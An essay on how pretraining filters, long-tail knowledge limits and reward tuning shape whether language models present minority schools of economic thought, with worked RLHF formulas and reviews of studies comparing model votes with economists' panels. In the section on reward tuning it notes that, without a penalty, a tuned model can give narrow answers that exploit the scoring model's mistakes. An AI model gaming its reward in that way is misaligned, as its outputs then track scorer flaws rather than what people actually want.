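Next, a classifier scored every remaining page for quality. Its developers had trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from good examples, which were mostly conversations with chatbots, instructions with answers, and explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A page therefore scored well if it read roughly like a helpful explanation. In a sample schedule in *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and use each page in the top 5% seven times.

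A schedule like this could change the conflict account's 10% share considerably. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages on inflation give that account and, for simplicity, that pages between the bottom 40% and the top 5% appear once. If 60 of the 100 fall in the bottom 40% and none reaches the top 5%, the account's share falls to 4.4%. If only 20 fall in the bottom 40% and 10 reach the top 5%, it rises to 15.6%.

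It is unknown which case is closer to the truth, because no study seems to have compared how filters treat different schools. Classifiers can pick up features that have little to do with quality. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), they may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that was trained on short texts and came to rate shorter texts more highly. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 filters in use or under study, including one that looks for text resembling Wikipedia. That filter would probably give a low score to a combative essay on the Mises Institute's site, while Olmo 3's classifier might give a high score to an MMT economist's patient explanation for the general public. Filters also vary in strictness, and *The Common Pile v0.1* set a very low threshold in order to remove only noise.

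Olmo 3 got its academic papers by another route, a crawler that collected 238 million PDFs from academic sites and paper repositories without bypassing paywalls. A journal article is therefore likely to be missing unless its author or publisher put a free copy online. Many mainstream economists and several heterodox institutes post their working papers online, so it is hard to say which schools lose more. A later step removed documents in which tables made up over 30% of the text or numbers over 20%. If that step changed the balance between schools, it probably did so by removing heavily statistical papers, which are more often mainstream.

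The developers also adjusted the mix of subjects. They trained many small models on different mixes, used the results to predict which mix would produce the best scores on a set of tests, and gave much more weight to science and software. This leaves less room for other subjects. The proportions within economics may not change, but the number of texts on each school of economic thought can fall, which affects how well a model learns about that school.

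### How much text a model needs about a subject

A few subjects account for most of the mentions in any large body of text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows this for country names in the training corpus of Olmo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The subjects with few mentions are called the long tail.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) is the classic study of the effect. For each of many factual questions, it counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the relationship was causal. The study estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents. The largest model it tested had 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers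 that store what a model has learned.

Newer models know far more, but the pattern persists. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and were relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

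where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If one school has a tenth of another's literature, the sum in brackets falls by 0.46. That would lower a score of 0.50 to 0.39. A model about twice as large would make up the difference. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores, so other things matter too, and Smith and colleagues used counts of published works because they could not see the models' training text.

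The gap is largest for obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). Post-Keynesian economics has far more than 32 works, so a large model should have learned its main texts. It is more likely to have missed currents within a school, such as the three kinds of Marxian inflation theory that Saad-Filho distinguished.

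A model's size also affects which works it recalls. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Eight of the nine references that the smallest Llama model gave for political science were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years. A small model asked about a minority school may therefore recall only its most famous texts, and recent work such as Hein's account of the 2021–2022 inflation would be among the first works it leaves out.

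A model can also store a fact and fail to use it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the fact and checking whether it could supply the rest, and they tested recall by asking ordinary questions in different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

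Rare facts fell furthest behind popular ones at the second step, recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It recalled 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones. Letting it reason before answering narrowed that gap to about 12 points.

A user who asks for a post-Keynesian analysis gives the model a cue, much as the original passage does, but the minister who asks only about inflation gives none. A model might therefore explain post-Keynesian theory well on request and still omit it by default. Calderon and colleagues did not test this, and the facts they used were simple, such as where a band first played. Reasoning from a school's premises is a different skill, and a model could fail at it even if it recalled every fact about the school.

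Even for simple facts, *LMEnt* (2025) found that how often a fact appears does not by itself determine what a model learns and forgets during training. When the fact first appears and the different ways texts refer to its subject may also affect this. The variation in wording could matter for post-Keynesians, whose work also goes under labels such as "Kaleckian".

### How reward tuning changes the odds

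After pre-training, a model can continue a text about inflation but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and score new answers. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the model can end up giving a narrow range of answers that exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

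If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the tuned one, $x$ the question and $y$ an answer, this kind of tuning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty, in which KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one:

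$$R(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the sum. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. The result has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had.

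Suppose the model now gives the New Keynesian account of inflation 90% of the time and the conflict account 10% of the time, and the conflict account receives 0.2 less reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of the conflict account fall by a factor of $\exp(0.2/0.1)$, or about 7.4. The model would then give it only 1.5% of the time.

The settings for generating answers can reduce the minority view's share further. Chatbots usually choose among continuations at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likely ones. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them so that they add up to one. The 1.5% becomes about 0.02%, or one person in 4,400. The table shows how much the minority view's share depends on the penalty.

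| β | Share after tuning | Share at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.0004% |

These figures use invented values for the reward gap and $\beta$ to illustrate the mechanism, and do not estimate what happens in any real model. The example assumes that the tuning reaches its exact optimum and that every answer contains one view. It also applies the temperature to whole answers. Real systems apply it to one token at a time, which gives the same result only if a single token decides which view the answer takes.

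The formula favors whichever account earns more reward, whether or not it is a minority view. If both accounts earned the same reward, the conflict account would stay at 10%, and if it earned 0.2 more, it would rise to 45%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether raters, and the scoring models trained on their ratings, score heterodox answers lower. Nobody seems to have measured this. The economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment agreed less with statements attributed to less mainstream names, but the people who rate chatbot answers are mostly not economists and may not know which names are mainstream. They might prefer whichever account sounds more familiar.

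A low starting probability limits how much a view can gain, even when raters like it. *SAGE* (2026) makes this point about reasoning tasks, where rare answers that earn reward gain only in proportion to their original probability. In the inflation example, an account that began at 0.1% and earned 0.2 more reward than its rival would reach only 0.7%.

Tuning can also make a minority answer rarer than it was in either the original model or the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a case with two possible answers, where each answer's share after tuning is proportional to its share in the original model multiplied by the share that the raters' preferences imply. If both shares are 10% for one answer, its share after tuning is 1.2%. If its original share is 1% and raters are evenly split, it stays at 1%. The paper calls the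 extreme form of this shrinkage "preference collapse" and warns that it could make a model discard minority opinions completely.

Actual training may narrow the range of answers more than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards fewer answers to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model can easily learn to produce one good answer every time but may be unable to match the ideal spread across many good answers, so with a small $\beta$ it tends to settle on a few. That argument concerns tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid. Economic policy advice can rarely be checked that way, so the argument may apply only in part.

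### Several views in one answer

The weakest part of the example is probably its assumption that each answer contains only one view. An answer can mention both accounts of inflation, and raters may prefer one that does.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this by comparing the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its tuned chat version. They asked both versions 434 questions on controversial subjects, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, and drew five answers to each. The tuned model's answers were more alike, scoring 0.36 on a measure of shared words from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the original model's. But the tuned model's answers were also longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37, and many more of them presented both sides, whereas most of the original model's answers said only yes or no.

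Lake and colleagues then checked whether tuning had removed useful content. They found that content appearing only in the original model's answers tended to be unhelpful. After tuning, people who asked the same question got more similar answers, but each answer covered more of the disagreement. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, tuning had reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

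The reward formula can produce this too. Suppose that before tuning, 85% of answers give only the New Keynesian account, 10% only the conflict account, and 5% both. Raters give the answers with both accounts 0.2 more than the purely New Keynesian ones, and the purely post-Keynesian ones 0.2 less. With $\beta$ at 0.1, answers that give only the conflict account fall to about 1%, but answers with both rise to 30%. The account now appears in 31% of answers, up from 15%. (At a temperature of 0.5 it would appear in only 16%.)

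The experiment is a limited guide to schools of thought. Its models are old and small, and its questions have two sides, whereas the minister's has at least five. Lake and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4, judge which content was helpful. If GPT-4 undervalued heterodox arguments, their loss would have looked like the removal of poor content. And an answer counts as presenting both sides even if it states one badly, so a token mention or a diluted version could be enough. Studies of viewpoint coverage directly measure how many viewpoints newer models express in an answer.

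Their second experiment suggests that tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. Given a few sample answers and some hints about content, the original model produced answers very similar to the tuned model's. If that holds more generally, post-training can make a model mention a school it learned about in pre-training, but cannot easily teach it a theory it didn't learn then.

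### What developers choose

Developers also choose which behaviour to reward, and their choices differ. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from the US, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed the same model its description in a new conversation and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the person. They didn't rely on opinion questionnaires, where a slight change in wording can change a model's answer.

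Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures whom Buyl and colleagues had linked with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. When the researchers compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with US models prompted in English, the US models were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that Google's Gemini favoured progressive values, while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism.

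These differences fit the idea that developers influence a model's outlook, but the study cannot show how. A Chinese company may use different text, different raters or explicit rules, and the language of the question separately affects the answer. A model that describes a Marxist politician favourably may also be unable to explain Marx's theory of value. The study does suggest that models do not all share one default answer, so one model could include a school that another omits.

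The examples used in post-training may have a political lean of their own. Ceron and colleagues found over six times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the sample conversations used to train Olmo 3 to follow instructions, a much larger imbalance than in pre-training. However, the model's positions leaned the same way before it was trained on these conversations as after.

A small set of examples can change a model's positions on subjects far from the ones the examples cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The right-leaning answers favoured supply-side policies, fiscal conservatism and free markets. All the answers were in dry academic prose, did not mention parties or politicians, and passed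 OpenAI's moderation checks. Graham and colleagues then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

The copies changed their positions on subjects the examples never mentioned, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning set moved answers on other subjects to the right by 0.19 on average, and the left-leaning set moved them to the left by 0.17. The training had some effect even on answers about holidays and food. Putting five of the examples in the prompt, without further training, changed the model's economics answers almost as much but changed its answers on other subjects much less.

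Practical advice had a similar effect. A set of 62 business and finance questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced about three quarters of the shift. Mixing in an equal amount of general-purpose data reduced the shift unevenly. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning copy still differed significantly on only two of ten subjects. The effect was also much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, which shifted 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

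The balanced set also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Its version of balance was to the right of where the model started, so a developer who adds balanced examples may still push the model in some direction.

Graham and colleagues measured movement between left and right, and their right-leaning economist is closer to a mainstream conservative than to an Austrian. Their result still raises the possibility of a similar effect on schools of thought. Suppose a central bank fine-tunes a model on several hundred of the bank's own answers, all of which take an inflation target for granted. The model might make the same assumption when a user asks for an Austrian perspective, even though none of the examples mentioned Austrians. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on New Keynesian examples and having Austrian economists judge its answers before and after. Nobody seems to have done this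 yet.

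## Model answers compared with those of a panel of economists

If training narrows the range of answers, different models should agree with each other more than economists do. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested this with statements that prominent economists had already voted on. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Models use the voting scale differently from economists, but that explains little of the gap. The gap is harder to interpret for minority schools, because the panel has hardly any members from them.

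### The panel and the prompt

The Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly asks economists to vote on short statements about the economy, using a five-point scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and to say how confident they are. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes them as senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the US and Europe. Gürdal and Torul collected the polls from November 2011 to January 2026 and removed statements that were not about economics or that relied on links or images. That left 885 statements and 45,983 responses, including abstentions, from 179 economists. About six in seven of the statements went to the US panel.

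They then gave the statements to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist, listed the five options, and asked for one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The prompt did not name a school, so these are default answers, though the words "expert academic economist" may have steered the models towards the mainstream. Every model ran at temperature zero, which makes it give its most likely answer. Only two DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, which they do by default.

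### Agreement among models and among economists

The 15 models form 105 pairs, and 3,419 pairs of economists voted on at least 100 of the same statements. Comparing the two groups is not entirely fair, because the models' votes are concentrated on one option. The table shows how often each group chose each option, excluding economists who abstained.

| Vote | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
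| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Two models that ignored the statements and voted at random in these proportions would still often coincide. The probability is the sum of the squared shares, which is about 0.44 for models and 0.28 for economists. A standard correction subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

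$$\frac{0.694-0.437}{1-0.437}\approx 0.46 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.391-0.277}{1-0.277}\approx 0.16$$

The first figure is for models and the second for economists, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The gap is still about 0.30, so the models' tendency to choose "Agree" does not account for it. This check is approximate because it pools all the statements and all the models, although the models differ a good deal (Grok 4.1 disagreed with 43.7% of the statements and GPT-5.2 with 15.5%). Correlations between votes lead to the same conclusion, averaging 0.653 for pairs of models and 0.374 for pairs of economists.

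Using models from different companies adds little variety of opinion. Two models from the same company agreed on 70.8% of statements, and two from different companies agreed on 69.2%. Buyl and colleagues found that models from different developers describe politicians differently, but the developer seems to have little effect on how a model answers economic statements. Eight of the 15 models, including at least one from each of the five companies, gave answers closer to those of the Harvard economist Raj Chetty than to those of any other panel member.

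To test whether the models agree because many of the statements have an obvious answer, Gürdal and Torul sorted the statements into three equal groups by how much the economists' votes varied. On the most settled third, models agreed with each other 79.6% of the time and economists 46.5%. On the most contested third, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. The economists' agreement was bound to fall, because their disagreement defined the groups, but the models still agreed most of the time on the statements that divided economists most. The models' rate of agreement was 1.7 times the economists' on the most settled third and about twice theirs on the most contested, although the gap narrowed from 33 to 30 percentage points.

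Temperature zero probably exaggerates the models' agreement, because each model then always gives its most likely answer. Suppose two models, sampled as chatbots normally are, would each answer "Agree" 60% of the time and "Disagree" 40% of the time. They would give the same answer in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). At temperature zero, both would always answer "Agree" and so match every time. Users of these models would therefore see somewhat more variety than the study found, but its data are not enough to determine how much.

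The models may also have been trained on the poll results. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* notes that the center publishes them, so every model's training text could include votes on older statements. If memorized results were the main cause of agreement, it should drop sharply on the newest statements. It fell only from 72% on statements from 2011–2018 to 66% on those from 2024–2026, although the latest models may have been trained on some of the recent results.

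These comparisons concern what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. A single vote records only one opinion, but the experiment by Lake and colleagues suggests that two models that both vote "Agree" might still describe the opposing case well when a minister asks an open question.

### What happens where economists disagree

Gürdal and Torul call a vote accurate when it matches the economists' most common vote. Gemini 3.0 Flash was the most accurate model, matching on 64.6% of statements, and Grok 4.1 was the least accurate, at 45.2%. An individual economist matched the most common vote 52.4% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models matched it more often than that, so they were more conventional than the typical member of the panel.

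The most common vote among economists may not be correct, so matching economists and being right need separate tests. If 40% of the economists choose "Agree" and the rest spread over the other options, a model that answers "Uncertain" counts as wrong, even though most of the economists did not choose "Agree" either. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge this. *EconCausal* (2025) scored answers against a benchmark instead of the most common vote. On one of its tasks, three economists got 23.3% of their questions right, compared with 50.3% for proprietary models and 39.0% for open ones, though the economists' score is rough because they answered only ten questions each.

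Models matched the panel less often on recent statements, which also tended to be more contested among the economists. Gürdal and Torul measured a model's error as its distance from the panel's most common vote on the five-point scale. The average error on a statement was 0.43 points larger when the standard deviation of the economists' votes was one point larger, and another 0.08 points larger when the share of "Uncertain" votes was ten percentage points higher. Once they controlled for both, the effect of a statement's date shrank by 74% and was no longer statistically significant.

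The models' accuracy falls as the economists' votes spread out, partly because anyone, including an economist, is then less likely to match the most common vote. The regression covers only models, so it doesn't show whether their accuracy fell faster than an individual economist's would. It also explains under 9% of the variation in error. But the pattern fits the idea that models do best when their training text supports one answer. A result for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, fits it too. Its error jumped by 0.21 points on statements published just after its training text ended. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, showed no significant jump.

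Every model matched the economists' most common vote less often on the 134 statements about what someone should do than on factual claims, with gaps of 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. The models therefore reflected even mainstream opinion less reliably on policy recommendations, where schools of thought differ most visibly.

Some models at least indicate that a question is disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Uncertain" to about a third of the statements. It gave that answer more often when economists disagreed, and it also lowered its stated confidence on those statements more than the other leading models did. Grok 4.1 answered "Uncertain" less than 1% of the time, however divided the economists were, so its users would get little warning that another school, or even another part of the mainstream, rejects the answer. On average, the models reported a confidence of 7.5 out of 10, compared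 with 5.8 for the economists.

Gürdal and Torul found that, among economists who had voted on the same statement, all 15 models were less likely to match those who reported high confidence. Each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of a match by 1.85 percentage points on average, so a model would be about 7 points less likely to match an economist with a confidence of 9 than one with a 5. This seems to be the result most relevant to minority views, because their explanation is that the most confident economists tend to hold minority positions, and that models trained to approximate the majority diverge from them.

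The finding may have a simpler explanation. Confident economists are presumably more likely to choose "Strongly Agree", an option the models almost never use. If an economist answers "Strongly Agree" and a model answers "Agree", the two do not match, even though the economist may share the majority view and hold it more firmly. Merging the strong and mild votes would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does this, the finding is only weak evidence that models neglect minority positions.

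### Freshwater votes and saltwater reasons

American economists sometimes divide their profession into freshwater and saltwater. Freshwater economists, named for the Great Lakes, where Chicago is, tend to trust markets more, while saltwater economists, named for the coasts, see more reasons for governments to intervene. Gürdal and Torul classed panel members from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, as freshwater, and those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They then compared how often a model matched each group with how often it matched economists from other institutions who had voted on the same statement.

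| Model | Freshwater advantage (percentage points) | Saltwater advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.24 | 1.04 |

Gürdal and Torul report a freshwater bias in 13 of the 15 models, but that figure compares freshwater economists with those outside both groups. The freshwater advantage was larger than the saltwater one in ten models, though some of the differences are too small to mean much, given standard errors of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points. It may be more relevant that nearly every number in the table is clearly above zero, which means that models matched economists from these few institutions more often than they matched the rest of an already elite panel. Most of them also matched Nobel laureates slightly more often than others, and all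 15 matched US panel members more often than European ones.

The reasons that models gave leaned the other way. To measure this, Gürdal and Torul needed to infer a position from a sentence or two of text. For each statement they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications, one for each point on the scale. A second program converted these and the model's own reasoning into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If $c_k$ is the similarity between the model's reasoning and the sample for position $k$, the model's reasoning gets a probability of

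$$\pi_k = \frac{\exp(c_k/0.01)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(c_j/0.01)}$$

for that position. Suppose the similarities are 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.69, going from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The formula gives "Agree" a probability of 73% and "Strongly Agree" 27%, and the other three almost nothing. The inferred vote is the average position weighted by these probabilities, here 4.26 out of 5.

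Because the formula divides by 0.01, a difference in similarity of only 0.01 makes one position 2.7 times as probable as another. This sensitivity matters for one of the study's main claims, that models reason with much more conviction than they vote. The method gave "Strongly Agree" an average probability of 22.3%, whereas models chose it 0.1% of the time. Gürdal and Torul think post-training suppresses the extreme votes. But embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and may be poor at telling firm agreement from mild agreement. The inferred votes matched the economists' most common vote at most 38% of the time, much less often than the models' actual votes did. That could mean the models reason differently from economists, or that the method is noisy. Applying the method to the economists' own written comments would help to tell which.

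For the comparison with schools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also simulated three economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of Hoover. Gürdal and Torul inferred each simulated economist's position on every statement and measured how far the models' reasoning was from it. The average distances were nearly equal, at 1.10 from Acemoglu, 1.12 from Saez and 1.16 from Cochrane. The difference was clearer on the 346 statements where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two points apart, with 14 of the 15 models closer to Acemoglu. GPT-4o, for example, was closer to Acemoglu on about 55% of these statements and to Cochrane on about 30%.

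Gürdal and Torul conclude that models reach freshwater conclusions through saltwater reasoning. That may be right, but they compared the votes with real economists and the reasons with simulated ones. If Claude plays Cochrane as more extreme than Cochrane is, every model will seem far from freshwater economics. A simulated economist is a requested answer, and nobody had checked that these three were faithful. Acemoglu and Saez both sit on the real panel, so their actual votes could provide such a check. (Experiments such as *Left Leaning Models* (2025) test for a political lean without imitating particular economists.)

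Both camps belong to the mainstream. Acemoglu and Cochrane disagree about how well markets work, but neither is a post-Keynesian like Hein or an Austrian like Mises, and a model could reproduce their dispute perfectly and still be unable to describe what Hein or Mises argued. Votes are also a poor guide to which school an economist belongs to. An Austrian and a New Keynesian might agree that a central bank had kept interest rates too low, each for reasons the other rejects.

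### The panel's verdict on MMT

The panel's membership limits the comparison. The Clark Center recruits from prestigious universities whose teaching helps define the mainstream, and none of the ten institutions with the most panel members is among the heterodox departments that Steelman listed. A model could therefore match every panel member's answers and still be unable to state a heterodox position.

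The panel did once vote on a heterodox school, in March 2019. The Clark Center's *Modern Monetary Theory* presents the two statements it considered under that school's name. The first was that a country "should not worry about government deficits" if its debts are in its own currency, since it can create the money to pay them. The second was that such countries "can finance as much real government spending as they want" by creating money. None of the 38 economists who took part agreed with either statement. On the first, 22 strongly disagreed, 15 disagreed and one had no opinion. On the second, 24 strongly disagreed, 11 disagreed and three had no opinion.

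MMT proponents might have voted the same way as the panel, so the result is less of a defeat for the theory than it looks. Andolfatto (2019), a mainstream economist who disagrees with many MMT views, objected in *The Chicago Booth Survey on MMT* that the panel included no MMT proponents and that neither statement follows from the theory. Nobody believes that governments face no limits on real resources, and MMT economists constantly refer to inflation as a constraint. Andolfatto suggested a more accurate version of the claim about deficits: a country with a floating exchange rate need not worry about technically defaulting on debt in its own currency, because it can always create the money to repay it. Hardly anyone disputes this version. Economists disagree about how much a government can spend before inflation rises, and the poll did not cover that question.

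The Clark Center could reply that it was testing the version of MMT in the news, which people were using to justify new public spending. That version deserved scrutiny, but some panelists were uneasy about the wording. Barry Eichengreen called the phrase about not worrying "a bit vague", and Richard Thaler wrote of the spending statement, "I don't like this question."

Agreement with the panel in this poll would be weak evidence that a model understands MMT. A model that rejects both statements agrees with the panel, and probably with MMT economists too, but it could do so whether it has learned the theory or the caricature. A model that answers "Disagree" would even count as inaccurate, because the most common vote was "Strongly Disagree". Models trained on the poll's page may also learn the caricature from it, since the page opens by defining MMT as the idea that such countries need not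 worry about deficits and debt.

### Other comparisons with experts

An earlier study came closer to asking about heterodox views. In *Revealed Preferences*, Coupé (2024) repeatedly put questions from several surveys of economists to ChatGPT. According to the abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on History and Philosophy of Economics* (2024), the older GPT-3.5 was a "one-handed economist", with strong opinions, and rarely gave the other side. GPT-4o was much more like an average economist. It was also more likely than economists to accept less mainstream or non-mainstream views about the economics profession.

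That last result counts against the idea that models always side with the mainstream, but it concerns views about the profession rather than theories of the economy. A model might agree that economists should be more open to other approaches and still give a minister purely New Keynesian advice. Iazdi, who did ask about policy recommendations, found no consistent orthodox or heterodox lean in them.

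One way to try to recover the missing variety is to tell a model to play many different people. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) did this in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*. They simulated thousands of households and experts, each with their own personal characteristics, prior expectations and knowledge, and repeated a survey on inflation and unemployment that real people had taken. The simulated respondents reproduced important differences between people, but their expectations and thoughts were still more alike than those of the humans.

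Forecasts can be less varied without being less accurate. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) simulated real forecasters using their personal details and gave the simulations economic data from the time. The simulated forecasters' predictions were similar to the humans' and often more accurate, particularly over medium and long horizons. That accuracy may be enough for a minister who only wants to know next year's inflation rate, but it doesn't help much with choosing a policy, because a New Keynesian and a post-Keynesian can forecast the same rate and still recommend opposite policies.

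In climate policy, which view is in the minority depends on which experts are asked. In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) gave ChatGPT the questions from a survey of almost 800 researchers in the natural and social sciences. ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the researchers on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing. On the other two, the researchers were divided but ChatGPT took a clear position. For instance, it strongly agreed that carbon pricing reduces the information regulators need.

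ChatGPT was less decisive about priorities. Asked how much effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility matter in judging a policy, it gave all four the highest rating. Only 6.5% of the researchers did that, while 33% gave the highest rating to exactly one. Treating everything as equally important may look neutral, but here it was an unusual position, and it avoided the choice that makes a recommendation useful. (When a colleague suggested telling ChatGPT to answer as a climate policy expert, some of its answers changed slightly.)

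The survey also asked about economic growth. Among the researchers, 27% favoured green growth, which relies on making growth compatible with the environment, and 28% favoured degrowth, under which rich countries would give up growth. The other 45% favoured "agrowth", roughly the view that policymakers should be indifferent to whether GDP grows. ChatGPT said it had no opinions but offered a "prevailing view" on each of three statements. Salekpay and colleagues read one reply as supporting green growth, another as supporting degrowth and the third as close to agrowth, and considered this inconsistent.

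The replies look better by the standards of Sorensen and colleagues. A user who read all three would have met each of the main positions, and two of the replies also named critics or described their objections. The study did not test whether degrowth supporters would recognise their own reasoning in those few sentences. Economists were more favourable to green growth than other researchers were, so a panel of economists alone would probably have made degrowth look more marginal than this survey did. A model that matched such a panel would seem accurate while underrepresenting a view that was about as common as green growth among climate policy researchers.

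## Experiments on which way models lean in economic policy

In the panel study, models' votes tilted slightly towards freshwater economics. But in two experiments designed to detect a lean, most of the models tested leaned left or favoured government intervention. A survey of Brazilian economists that directly addressed orthodox and heterodox economics found no consistent lean. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the first of the two experiments measured models' values, the second measured their mistakes, and the survey measured how economists read the models' answers.

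### What models value in a policy

Chupilkin, an economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, describes the first experiment in *Left Leaning Models*. In a typical prompt, he told the model that it was the finance minister of Country X, that the cabinet would soon decide on a large fiscal stimulus, and that staff economists had forecast its effects. The forecasts covered seven outcomes, each with two possible values. The model had to reply with a single number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Chupilkin tested all 128 combinations of outcomes for each of five kinds of policy. He put each prompt to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 times, which produced 64,000 scores.

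Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment and use it to find out what people care about when several considerations compete. Every combination appears equally often, so the weight of an outcome is the difference between two averages. GPT-4o mini's scores averaged 69 when forecast unemployment was low and 53 when it was high, which gives unemployment a weight of 16 points. The table shows how much the higher value of each outcome changed the score, first across all five policies and then only for prompts that cast the model as a central bank governor voting on interest rates.

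| Outcome | Higher and lower value | All policies | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Higher or lower rate | −15.9 | −17.5 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution rise or fall | −14.5 | −15.9 |
| Income inequality | Gini index up or down 2 points | −14.3 | −14.0 |
| Financial risk | Bank stress more likely, or stability | −12.7 | −18.1 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP, or below 60% | −9.0 | −9.6 |
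| Inflation | 5%, or about 2% | −7.1 | −12.9 |
| Growth | 2 points or 0.5 points above the baseline | +2.9 | −0.5 |

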